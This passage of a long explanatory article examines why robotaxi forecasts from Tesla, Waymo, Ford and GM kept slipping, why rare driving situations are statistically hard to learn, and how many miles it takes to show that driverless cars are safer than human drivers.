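Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a conference in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints and that it would be decades before self-driving cars were everywhere. This was convenient for Waymo, which was a few weeks from opening a paid service in a small part of the Phoenix area. If limits are permanent, a limited service is the real product rather than a disappointing first version. Still, Krafcik's account has held up better than anyone else's on the list, since every robotaxi service still runs inside a bounded area eight years later.

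Krafcik's description also differed from what Google had said before. Urmson had talked about a car that would make a driving licence unnecessary, while Krafcik's might never go everywhere a licensed driver can.

In April 2019, five months after Krafcik's remarks, Ford's chief executive at the time, Hackett, said the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and that the first ones would be limited to narrow uses within set areas. Ford kept its 2021 date anyway. Hackett's admission deserves some weight because he had little to gain from casting doubt on his own company's target. Less than two weeks after Hackett spoke, Musk promised the million robotaxis.

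Musk made a similar admission in July 2021, when he wrote on Twitter that he had not expected general self-driving to be so hard, though the difficulty was obvious in retrospect. This also looks like a statement against his interest, since customers had already paid thousands of dollars for the finished product. It did help Tesla in one way, because if driving requires solving a large part of real-world AI, a company that solves it is worth far more than a carmaker. The admission had no visible effect on his dates. In April 2022 he forecast that Tesla would match or exceed human ability that year, although someone who finds a problem much harder than expected should normally move the finish date back by more than a year.

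Musk's explanation in January 2026 was that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". He was replying to a former Apple and Rivian employee who had written about the gap between demonstrations and products and praised Tesla's lead in data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had just announced that it was working with carmakers on automated driving, and CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) interprets Musk's post as meaning that Nvidia was years behind. Tesla had nearly 6 billion miles by the end of September 2025 and about 7 billion in December, so the 10 billion threshold favored Tesla, which was much closer to it than a newcomer would be.

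The number was also awkward because it implied that Tesla had been nowhere near ready when Musk promised unsupervised driving for the end of 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) makes this point and adds that he had earlier put the requirement at 6 billion miles. The second complaint is weaker. The 6 billion figure comes from a plan Musk published in 2016, in which he estimated how many miles regulators worldwide would want to see before giving approval, not how much data the software needed to learn.

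The 10-billion-mile figure could at least be tested. Tesla passed it during 2026, but Electrek reported that no unsupervised release for customers followed. As of December, customers' cars still need an attentive driver. The robotaxi service did grow that year, so the extra miles may well have helped. But nothing special seems to have happened at 10 billion miles. More data covers more of the long tail of rare situations, but that gives no reason to expect a sudden change at any particular mileage.

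#### Sensors and computing

Companies rarely blame their hardware for missed dates. In 2016 Tesla said that all its new cars had the equipment needed for full self-driving, which later proved wrong. According to Inverse's timeline, Musk had announced by August 2018 that Tesla was designing a new chip for self-driving. In January 2025 he conceded on an earnings call that customers who had bought Full Self-Driving with the computer that used this chip would need another upgrade.

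Musk's admission is credible because it meant Tesla would have to pay to replace the computers in cars that lacked a capability it had sold to customers. But the older computers can't explain the whole delay, since new Teslas with newer computers also need supervision.

#### Cost

Cost was the main reason companies gave for stopping. Rinehart recounts that Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 and Lyft did the same in 2021, under pressure to save money during the pandemic. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which shut down.

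Farley, Hackett's successor at Ford, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Argo had failed to attract new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell to ordinary car buyers much sooner. Farley's account suited that decision because he presented the closure as a sensible use of money instead of an engineering failure. But "a long way off" is also a judgement about the technology, because Ford would have judged the spending differently if it had expected a working driverless fleet in 2024.

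In December 2024 GM ended Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources needed to build up the business and a more competitive market. It moved Cruise's engineers to its own driver-assistance work and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM's explanation leaves out an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. California then suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In July 2024 GM also shelved the Origin, Cruise's planned shuttle with no steering wheel, citing regulatory uncertainty about its unusual design.

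GM's stated reasons appear to be true. Running a robotaxi fleet is expensive, and Waymo was well ahead by then. But Cruise was also expensive in 2022, when GM was keen to expand it. Cruise had since lost its permits and much of its credibility, and by citing cost, GM could leave the business without dwelling on either loss.

Cost better explains why some companies quit and others stayed than why all of them were late. Alphabet can fund Waymo from its search and cloud profits, as Ehsan notes, so Waymo could continue despite being years behind schedule. Ford and GM, which quit, also had to pay to retool their factories for electric cars. All three had overestimated how quickly the software would improve.

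#### Regulation

Musk has made his forecasts conditional on regulatory approval since at least 2016, and the need for approval does sometimes hold Tesla back. In July 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, said the company would run a service with someone in the driver's seat while it waited for approval. The legal obstacle he described exists in California, which requires a person in Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis.

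Texas gives a cleaner comparison. In 2025 the state required no permit for a company that wanted to run driverless cars, and Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin with nobody at the wheel. Tesla kept a monitor in its Austin cars for the whole of that year. The law can't have been the reason there, so it must have been that Tesla did not yet trust the software enough, or wanted more evidence before it did. (Before the launch Musk had said that the company was being "super paranoid about safety", which amounts to much the same thing.)

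By July 2026 Tesla was stressing local rules and caution, which brought its public position close to Waymo's. Before the Austin launch, Musk had described Tesla's technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. A year later Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told analysts on a call that "regulatory situations are different city by city", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters story. Musk said on the same call that he preferred to expand cautiously, PBS reported.

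#### Public trust

No company on the list blamed its delay mainly on a loss of public trust, even though the Cruise crash is the clearest case of a single event stopping a service. Brin predicted in 2012 that a self-driving car would face "far more scrutiny than any human driver would", and thought that appropriate. Developers may avoid the subject now because it would lead people to ask what they did to lose that trust.

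### What Tesla stands to gain

Tesla has changed its account more often than the other developers, and its share price depends more on that account. In July 2026 its stock traded at over 166 times expected earnings, far above other carmakers, largely because investors expect robotaxis and humanoid robots to become its main business. The day after the more guarded call, the shares were down 9.8%, which cut the company's value by more than $140 billion. Tesla had also reported lower profits, so the change of tone doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, Barclays analysts had written that month that many investors already thought the rollout was slow, and a chief executive in that position has an obvious incentive to promise too much.

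Musk's forecast of December 3 returned to the tone of his earlier ones. Tesla's market value was then $1.68 trillion, about 196 times its expected 2027 earnings. Ehsan stresses that the forecast was Musk's own and not company guidance.

Tesla's business plan has changed more than its forecasts have. The 2019 plan was for owners to earn $30,000 a year by running their cars as robotaxis. Musk now expects Tesla to own "the vast majority" of the Cybercab fleet, and told a shareholder who asked about buying one that "the taxi life is a hard life". Cybercabs run only inside geofenced areas and have no steering wheel, so an owner could not drive one anywhere else. A company-owned fleet that stays within mapped boundaries is close to the business Waymo has run in Phoenix since 2020.

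## Why are rare situations so hard for a driving system to learn?

Rare events are still the most convincing reason developers have given for the delay. Engineers have to come across a rare situation before they can improve how the car handles it. The system then has to learn from a handful of examples scattered among recordings of ordinary driving. The car also has to cope with situations that nobody has recorded.

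### Surprises that keep coming

Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a car may never become acceptably safe through "drive/fail/fix", the obvious method of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving on. Whether this works for rare situations depends on how many different types of surprise exist, which can't be determined from the rate of surprises alone.

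*Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's 2018 slides for a NASA workshop, illustrates the problem by comparing two imaginary worlds. The numbers here differ slightly from his. In both worlds, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. World A has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million miles. World B has a million types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles, about a year's driving for Waymo, and engineers permanently fix every type the first time it appears.

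Over that distance, the fleet in world A would meet each type 20 times on average. The chance of missing a given type is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million, so the engineers have almost certainly fixed all 100. In world B, the fleet would meet each type only 0.002 times on average, and the chance that a given type has not yet appeared is e^(−0.002), or 99.8%.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
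| Types of surprise | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Types fixed after 200 million miles | 100 | about 2,000 |
| Share of types left | almost none | 99.8% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | trillions | 100,200 |

The engineers in world B have done 20 times as much repair work, with almost no benefit. To find half the types, their fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 350 years at its present rate. All the vehicles in the United States together drive that far in about eight days.

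A developer who has just started cannot tell which world the cars are in, because the first million miles produce about ten surprises in either world, nearly all of different types. By 20 million miles, surprises in world A are one-seventh as frequent as they were at the start, while those in world B are just as frequent as before. Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles when Brin made his forecasts in 2012. At this rate, they would have encountered three surprises in either world.

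Real roads presumably lie in between, with some common types and a great many rare ones. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman suggests a rough 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. Fixing that 10% would make the car ten times as reliable, and progress would look rapid. It would then slow sharply, because the remaining problems would be spread thinly over the other 90% of types.

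The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that every repair works and that the list of types never changes. Koopman describes a test car taken to Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A new city, season or kind of scooter can also add to the list. Koopman and two co-authors pointed out in 2019 that Halloween costumes, a flood or a clock change can present many cars in a fleet with an unfamiliar situation at once, before engineers have had time to repair anything.

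The real distribution may be heavy-tailed, with so much probability in rare events that new ones keep turning up however far the fleet drives. This is uncertain, and Koopman put a question mark after the term on his own slide. The closest measurements concern how other drivers behave. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the likely margin of error (one standard deviation), then counted how often real vehicles strayed from the prediction by more than five times that margin. Under a bell curve, this would happen less than once in a million observations. In recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from three continents, including Waymo's, it happened on average about 71,000 times as often as it would under a bell curve.

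The factor of 71,000 looks too big, because it would put slightly over 4% of the probability beyond five standard deviations, and no distribution can put more than 4% there. The network's margins were probably too narrow for some of the data, which would inflate the result. Even so, a heavy-tailed curve fitted the recordings far better than a bell curve. Extreme moves by other drivers are much more common than a bell curve implies.

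This is only indirect evidence for world B, because it concerns how extreme the deviations are, not how many types exist. Violent braking is arguably one type of event, regardless of its severity. A developer's own log would be better evidence if it recorded how many of each month's surprises were new. Koopman recommends tracking how often new edge cases appear, but adds that a long period without new ones would not prove that the engineers had found them all. The remaining ones could be too rare to be worth searching for on the road.

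### The curse of rarity

Even after a fleet has recorded a rare event, the software still has to learn from it. Liu and Feng argue that this is hard for a separate, mathematical reason, which they call the "curse of rarity".

Training starts with a score, f, that measures how well the network does on an example X, such as a few seconds of recorded driving. The score depends on the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient, ∇f, is the direction in which to nudge those numbers so that the score rises fastest. Ideally the developer would use the gradient of the average score over all driving. Nobody can compute that, so the training program estimates it from a batch of n examples:

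estimated gradient = (1/n) × [∇f(X₁) + ∇f(X₂) + … + ∇f(Xₙ)]

Now let ρ be the share of the data that is safety-critical, meaning the near misses, crashes and other moments from which the network can learn something about safety. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary examples push the parameters in directions that cancel out on average. In that case a second estimate would be just as accurate on average:

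filtered estimate = (1/n) × [the same sum, with every ordinary example counted as zero]

The two estimates differ in how much they jump about from batch to batch, which statisticians measure as variance. If ordinary examples produce gradients as large as critical ones do, then Liu and Feng's theorem gives, for each parameter:

variance of the full estimate ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the filtered estimate

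If one example in a million is critical, the full estimate has at least a million times the variance.

The proof is short. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Both estimates have the same mean. Counting ordinary examples as zero removes their squares from the total, and if those squares are typically as large as the critical ones, only a share ρ of the total remains. (The 2024 version in *Nature Communications* defines rarity as r = −log₁₀ρ and writes the factor as 10ʳ, which is why it describes the variance as growing exponentially. This is the same result as in Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, since a share of one in a million has a rarity of 6.)

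For the useful signal to be about as large as the noise, the filtered estimate needs a batch of very roughly 1/ρ examples, while the full estimate needs roughly 1/ρ². If ρ is one in a million, the filtered estimate needs about a million examples, enough to include about one critical moment, and the full estimate needs about a trillion.

How far should anyone believe this? The weak point is the assumption that ordinary and critical examples produce gradients of the same typical size. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network is bad at everything. A network that has learned to follow a lane makes only small errors on an empty road, and in most training schemes small errors produce small gradients. Let g be the average squared gradient of an ordinary example divided by that of a critical one. For very small ρ, the theorem's factor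 of 1/ρ then becomes about 1 + g/ρ:

| Typical size of an ordinary gradient, compared with a critical one | Extra variance if one example in a million is critical |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,000,000 times |
| One tenth | 10,000 times |
| One hundredth | 100 times |
| One thousandth | 2 times |

So the penalty could be anywhere from severe to trivial, depending on how small the network's errors on ordinary data become. Those errors probably never reach zero, even for a very good prediction network, because other drivers are partly unpredictable.

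The theorem's two assumptions are also hard to satisfy at the same time. Gradients are most nearly equal in size at the start of training, but those from ordinary driving do not cancel out then, because an untrained network has nearly everything to learn from it. Cancelling becomes plausible only later, when the ordinary gradients have shrunk. Liu and Feng's own example avoids this problem because its model learns a different task, making the surrounding cars in a simulation behave dangerously, and uneventful driving teaches it nothing useful even at the start. They say that both assumptions simplify the analysis and need not hold strictly in practice. For a network that is learning to drive, the millionfold figure is best read as an extreme case, but the general claim that ordinary data drown out rare events still holds.

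Waymo's own data suggest a less extreme ratio. To build *WOD-E2E*, its collection of rare scenarios, the company searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, according to *WOD-E2E*. That leaves roughly 2,000 miles, or one mile in 3,000. These scenes are difficult, but most are nowhere near a crash. Liu and Feng say that the imbalance in safety-critical recognition tasks often exceeds a million to one, and that the usual techniques for unbalanced data can handle only about a thousand to one.

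Filtering the data for critical moments, as Waymo did, is the obvious solution, but it requires a person or program to recognise those moments. Crash recordings are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car responded successfully, and much of a crash recording may show uneventful driving before the danger develops. Waymo's search relied partly on labels from its own detection, tracking and prediction software. The search could therefore miss hazards that this software failed to detect, which are among those engineers most need to find.

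Rare situations also become harder to learn as the car improves. A safer car has fewer dangerous moments, so each new million miles contains fewer useful examples.

Liu and Feng write that the shape of the distribution, "whether it exhibits a long tail or not, is not essential". Their claim is compatible with Koopman's because the two concern different stages of the work. Worlds A and B have the same share of critical miles, so the theorem gives the same penalty in both, and a perfect filter would remove it in both. Engineers in world A would then have everything they needed, while those in world B would have 2,000 well-chosen examples and no recordings of the other 998,000 types. The shape of the tail therefore matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to keep driving and fixing.

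### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

Surprises on the road can come from unusual things, such as a kangaroo, but also from combinations of ordinary ones, such as a road worker holding up a stop sign. A catalogue of 1,000 common objects, road features and weather conditions contains about 166 million different groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, such as a red van beside a letterbox in drizzle. But if even one in a hundred confused the software, there would be more than a million types of surprise.

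Some of the failures Koopman showed in 2018 were of this kind. One vision system missed a person standing next to a light pole, and another dropped a cyclist from its list of objects when the cyclist was in front of a dark vehicle. People, poles, cyclists and dark vehicles are all common in training data, and a test with a cyclist against a plain background would not have revealed the problem. Koopman also asks how a car would interpret a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

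Engineers call input that differs from the training data "out-of-distribution". If a car's training data come from dry days and rainy days, a road that is still damp an hour after the rain is somewhere between the two, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road is far outside both, so the software has no similar examples to rely on. Koopman adds an easily overlooked case, in which an event is a normal part of the world but too rare to have appeared in the sample. He compares it to estimating lottery payouts from a million Powerball tickets. At the official odds of one in 292 million, such a sample has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a jackpot.

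A network trained simply to copy expert drivers performs poorly in situations that the experts' data do not cover, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Good drivers rarely slide towards a kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from a slide.

Rare situations would be less dangerous if the software could reliably detect that it had not learned to handle them, because the car could then slow down, stop or call for remote assistance. But Koopman says that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about the cases they have not learned. A typical classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the categories in its training data. If those categories are people, vehicles and signs, it has to divide its confidence among those three even when the object is a yellow tarpaulin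 blowing across the road. Unless developers add examples of unfamiliar objects, the network is not trained to give uncertain results for the tarpaulin, and it may label it a person or a sign with complete confidence.

Developers can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar input, but the rarity of real surprises makes such an alarm hard to use. Suppose real surprises occur once per 100,000 miles and the alarm catches all of them, but it also goes off by mistake once per 1,000 miles. There would be 100 false alarms for every real one. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have about 550 false alarms a day, each of which might make a car hesitate in traffic. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the hesitation, but the alarm would then miss some real surprises.

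Software that seems excellent on familiar roads may still be far less reliable there than a driverless car needs to be. People often sum up the difficulty with rare situations by calling AI "brittle", meaning that it works very well within certain bounds and breaks as soon as it leaves them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) disputes both claims, and the first is the more misleading one for cars.

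Human drivers are the best evidence that rarity is not the whole problem. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. A new driver in world B would have seen essentially none of the million types, yet most people get past most strange things on the road, often just by slowing down. They also have about 16 years of experience of how people, dogs and footballs move, so the comparison slightly overstates how quickly they learn. A general ability to cope with the unfamiliar would deal with a large part of world B without the system having to meet each type first. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that better reasoning, rather than more data, is the key to handling the long tail. Koopman is less hopeful, and considers machine learning "uneven at best at faking common sense". If he is right, developers have to find the types one by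 one.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" is a rule of thumb for how long it takes to make a system more reliable. He explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine takes it to 99% and the third to 99.9%. Each step cuts failures by a factor of ten, but according to Karpathy, "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, though he was not sure of the number.

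The rule explains why demonstrations mislead people. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he concluded that the technology was very close. But a car that fails once every 100 miles has a 74% chance of completing a 30-mile drive without a failure. By Liu and Feng's figure, human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. Getting from one failure in 100 miles to one in 100 million takes six more nines. At two or three nines every five years, that would take 10 to 15 years, so someone applying the rule in 2014 would have expected to wait until between 2024 and 2029. This estimate is crude, since most failures do not kill anyone, but it is better than nearly all of the companies' forecasts.

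However, equal work per nine is one engineer's impression, and older research on ordinary software suggests that each nine takes more work than the last. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) studied what happens when programmers test a large program and fix each bug as it appears. A single bug has a constant chance of showing up in each test, so the chance that it survives falls exponentially as testing goes on. If a program had only one bug, or many equally common ones, its failure rate would also fall exponentially, and each nine would take the same amount of testing, as in World A.

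Large programs contain bugs of very different frequencies. After a million hours of testing, the programmers have probably found any bug that shows up every 100,000 hours. A bug that shows up every 100 million hours hardly matters yet. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in a million hours, and removing those takes several million hours more, by which time slightly rarer bugs dominate. Brady and colleagues show that for a large system, over a wide range of testing times, the effects of all the bugs add up to a simple law:

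failure rate ≈ k ÷ t

Here t is the total amount of testing and k is a constant that depends on the program and on how broadly the programmers test it. An earlier study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems found the same pattern. Under this law, each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as much total testing as the one before.

For a robotaxi fleet, the reason is easy to see. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so the fleet has to drive ten times as far to collect the same number of them. (Showing the public that a car is safe takes miles too, but here the engineers only want failures to learn from.) Suppose that they need 100 failures to work on at each stage, and that the fleet drives 200 million miles a year, as Waymo's does:

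| Miles between failures | Miles needed to see 100 failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 18 days |
| 1 million | 100 million | 6 months |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 5 years |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 50 years |

Karpathy and Brady and colleagues could both be right, because he was talking about work and they were talking about exposure. Engineers might put in the same effort for each additional nine of reliability if each time they also get a fleet ten times larger, or tools that get ten times as much out of every mile. A company with neither would take longer to reach each nine than the one before.

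If failures fall in inverse proportion to mileage, the growth of Tesla's training data from 6 billion miles to Musk's threshold of 10 billion would have removed 40% of them, a useful gain, but only about a fifth of a nine. Waymo's autonomous mileage has grown 10 to 15 times since 2020, which would have cut its failures by the same factor, adding one nine or slightly more. If Waymo's cars have improved by much more than that, better software and tools must account for the rest.

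The law dates from the 1990s and may not apply neatly to neural networks. Programmers fix bugs one at a time, whereas retraining a network on one strange scene may improve its handling of many similar ones, so reliability could improve faster than the law predicts. But retraining can also fail to fix the problem, or damage something that used to work. Brady and colleagues also made an observation that seems to fit robotaxis well. When a thoroughly tested program goes to a different tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly, because the first one had explored only some of the possible inputs. A new city may similarly expose important faults in a car that has already driven a hundred million miles elsewhere.

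Patel suggested to Karpathy that later nines might take less work than earlier ones. He argued that much of the delay came from building basic perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road, and that large AI models now come with a good deal of that. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide so much "for free", and said they still have many gaps. Simulation might also help. O'Kelly and colleagues built a simulator that seeks out dangerous situations, and in a motorway test it produced them 2 to 20 times as often as random sampling did. Even a twentyfold gain is equivalent to only 1.3 nines, though, and a simulator that left out kangaroos would not have prepared the car in Australia for them.

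Driving more miles will not be enough to reach the next nine of reliability quickly. At its current rate, Waymo would need nine years to multiply its 200 million driverless miles by ten, and 90 more to do it again. If its total kept doubling every year, each tenfold increase would take a little over three years.

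## How many miles does it take to show that a driverless car is safe?

Driving more miles helps engineers find a car's faults and helps everyone else judge whether it is safe. The number of miles needed to judge safety depends mainly on how rare the harm is. A few million can be enough to answer a question about injuries, and Waymo has driven far more than that. Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's total is too small to answer a question about them.

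### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

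e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

95% upper limit on r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives a million miles without an injury, the statistical rule of three implies only that its injury rate is probably below three per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without killing anyone to show that its death rate was no higher. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

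A fleet needs many more miles to measure its death rate precisely. The random scatter in a count of k deaths is about √k, so it shrinks relative to the count as deaths accumulate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than people. If h is the human rate and r the fleet's true rate, then a fleet that wants an 80% chance of passing the test at 95% confidence needs

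n = r × [2.49 ÷ (h − r)]²

Small improvements are extremely hard to demonstrate, because halving the gap between the human and driverless death rates roughly quadruples the miles needed. Showing a 20% cut in deaths would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% cut would take 215 billion.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
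| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Most of these distances were impractical to drive in 2016. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. A hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover the first distance in the table and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

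Waymo, which now publishes a running comparison with human drivers, reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. (Press reports in August used an older figure, "more than 200 million.") That total exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns and is just under the 275 million for deaths. It is still far below the figures in the billions. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

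Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds, though. They argued that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release, and Waymo did not prove its cars safe that way. It drove nearly all of these miles after opening a driverless service. In September 2020, just before that service opened to the public, Waymo had driven 65,000 driverless miles. Even if nobody was hurt in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 46 injury crashes per million miles, about 12 times the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison today. The company had to rely on other evidence, such as miles with safety drivers, simulation and engineering analysis.

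### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

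The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles. Waymo notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's record with the crash rate makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events. This calculation treats the human rate as known.

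| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Average drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

All three rows include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo.

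The serious-injury figure is the most striking, but it is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo's earlier release, which covered driving through December 2025, reported 35 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 92% reduction, which also implies that its cars had three. Waymo therefore seems to have recorded no new serious-injury crashes in the first 100 million miles of 2026, a distance over which average drivers would have had about 20. Reporting delays may explain part of this, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until a police report classifies it as serious. But if three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

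The improvement varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
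| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and almost half of Waymo's. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

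The method has passed peer review in studies covering fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, a Waymo team, that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A second paper, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types, with the largest reduction at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

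### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so the data contain at most three fatal crashes, unless police reports are still pending for some crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
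|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Only a completely clean record would bring the limit down to about the human rate of 2013. The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then jumped from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Measured against 1.37, a fleet would need only 219 million miles without a death, so worse human driving made the test easier to pass. The national rate is also a rough comparison for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

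It would be surprising if a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes than average had more fatal ones, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to rule that out. If its true death rate is 80% below the human rate of 2013, it has about an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show statistically that its rate is below the human one. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is much higher because it applied to a car only 20% better than people.

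### Is the comparison fair?

Not everyone accepts these numbers. In the Bloomberg CityLab essay *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that the question is open and that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and doesn't expect anyone to know the net effect on safety at scale for years.

#### The human benchmark

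The "average driver" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average far too low a standard. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows the effect of replacing the driving that people do now. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Both sides have a point, but the choice of human benchmark matters less because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is so large. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock cite. Even if a careful driver had half the average rate for every kind of crash, Waymo would still have 90% fewer serious crashes and 64% fewer injury crashes than that driver. Its advantage on injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high. Without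 Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries, the original 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%.

Drivers of newer cars are another demanding comparison, since those cars have better brakes and more driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

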